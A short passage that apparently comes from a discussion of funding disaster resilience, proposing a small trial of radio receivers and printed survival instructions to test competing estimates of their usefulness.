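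A funder could test this before paying for the full programme. If the whole $5 million went on receivers, they would cost $1,250 each, so 50 would cost about $60,000. The funder could place them in one region, send a message without using phones or the internet, and count how many people had heard it correctly three days later. The funder could also give the printed instructions to people who have never farmed and see what they manage to grow or build, as the researchers recommend. If most of them failed, Sandberg's 3 percent would look closer to the truth than the poll's 40 percent.
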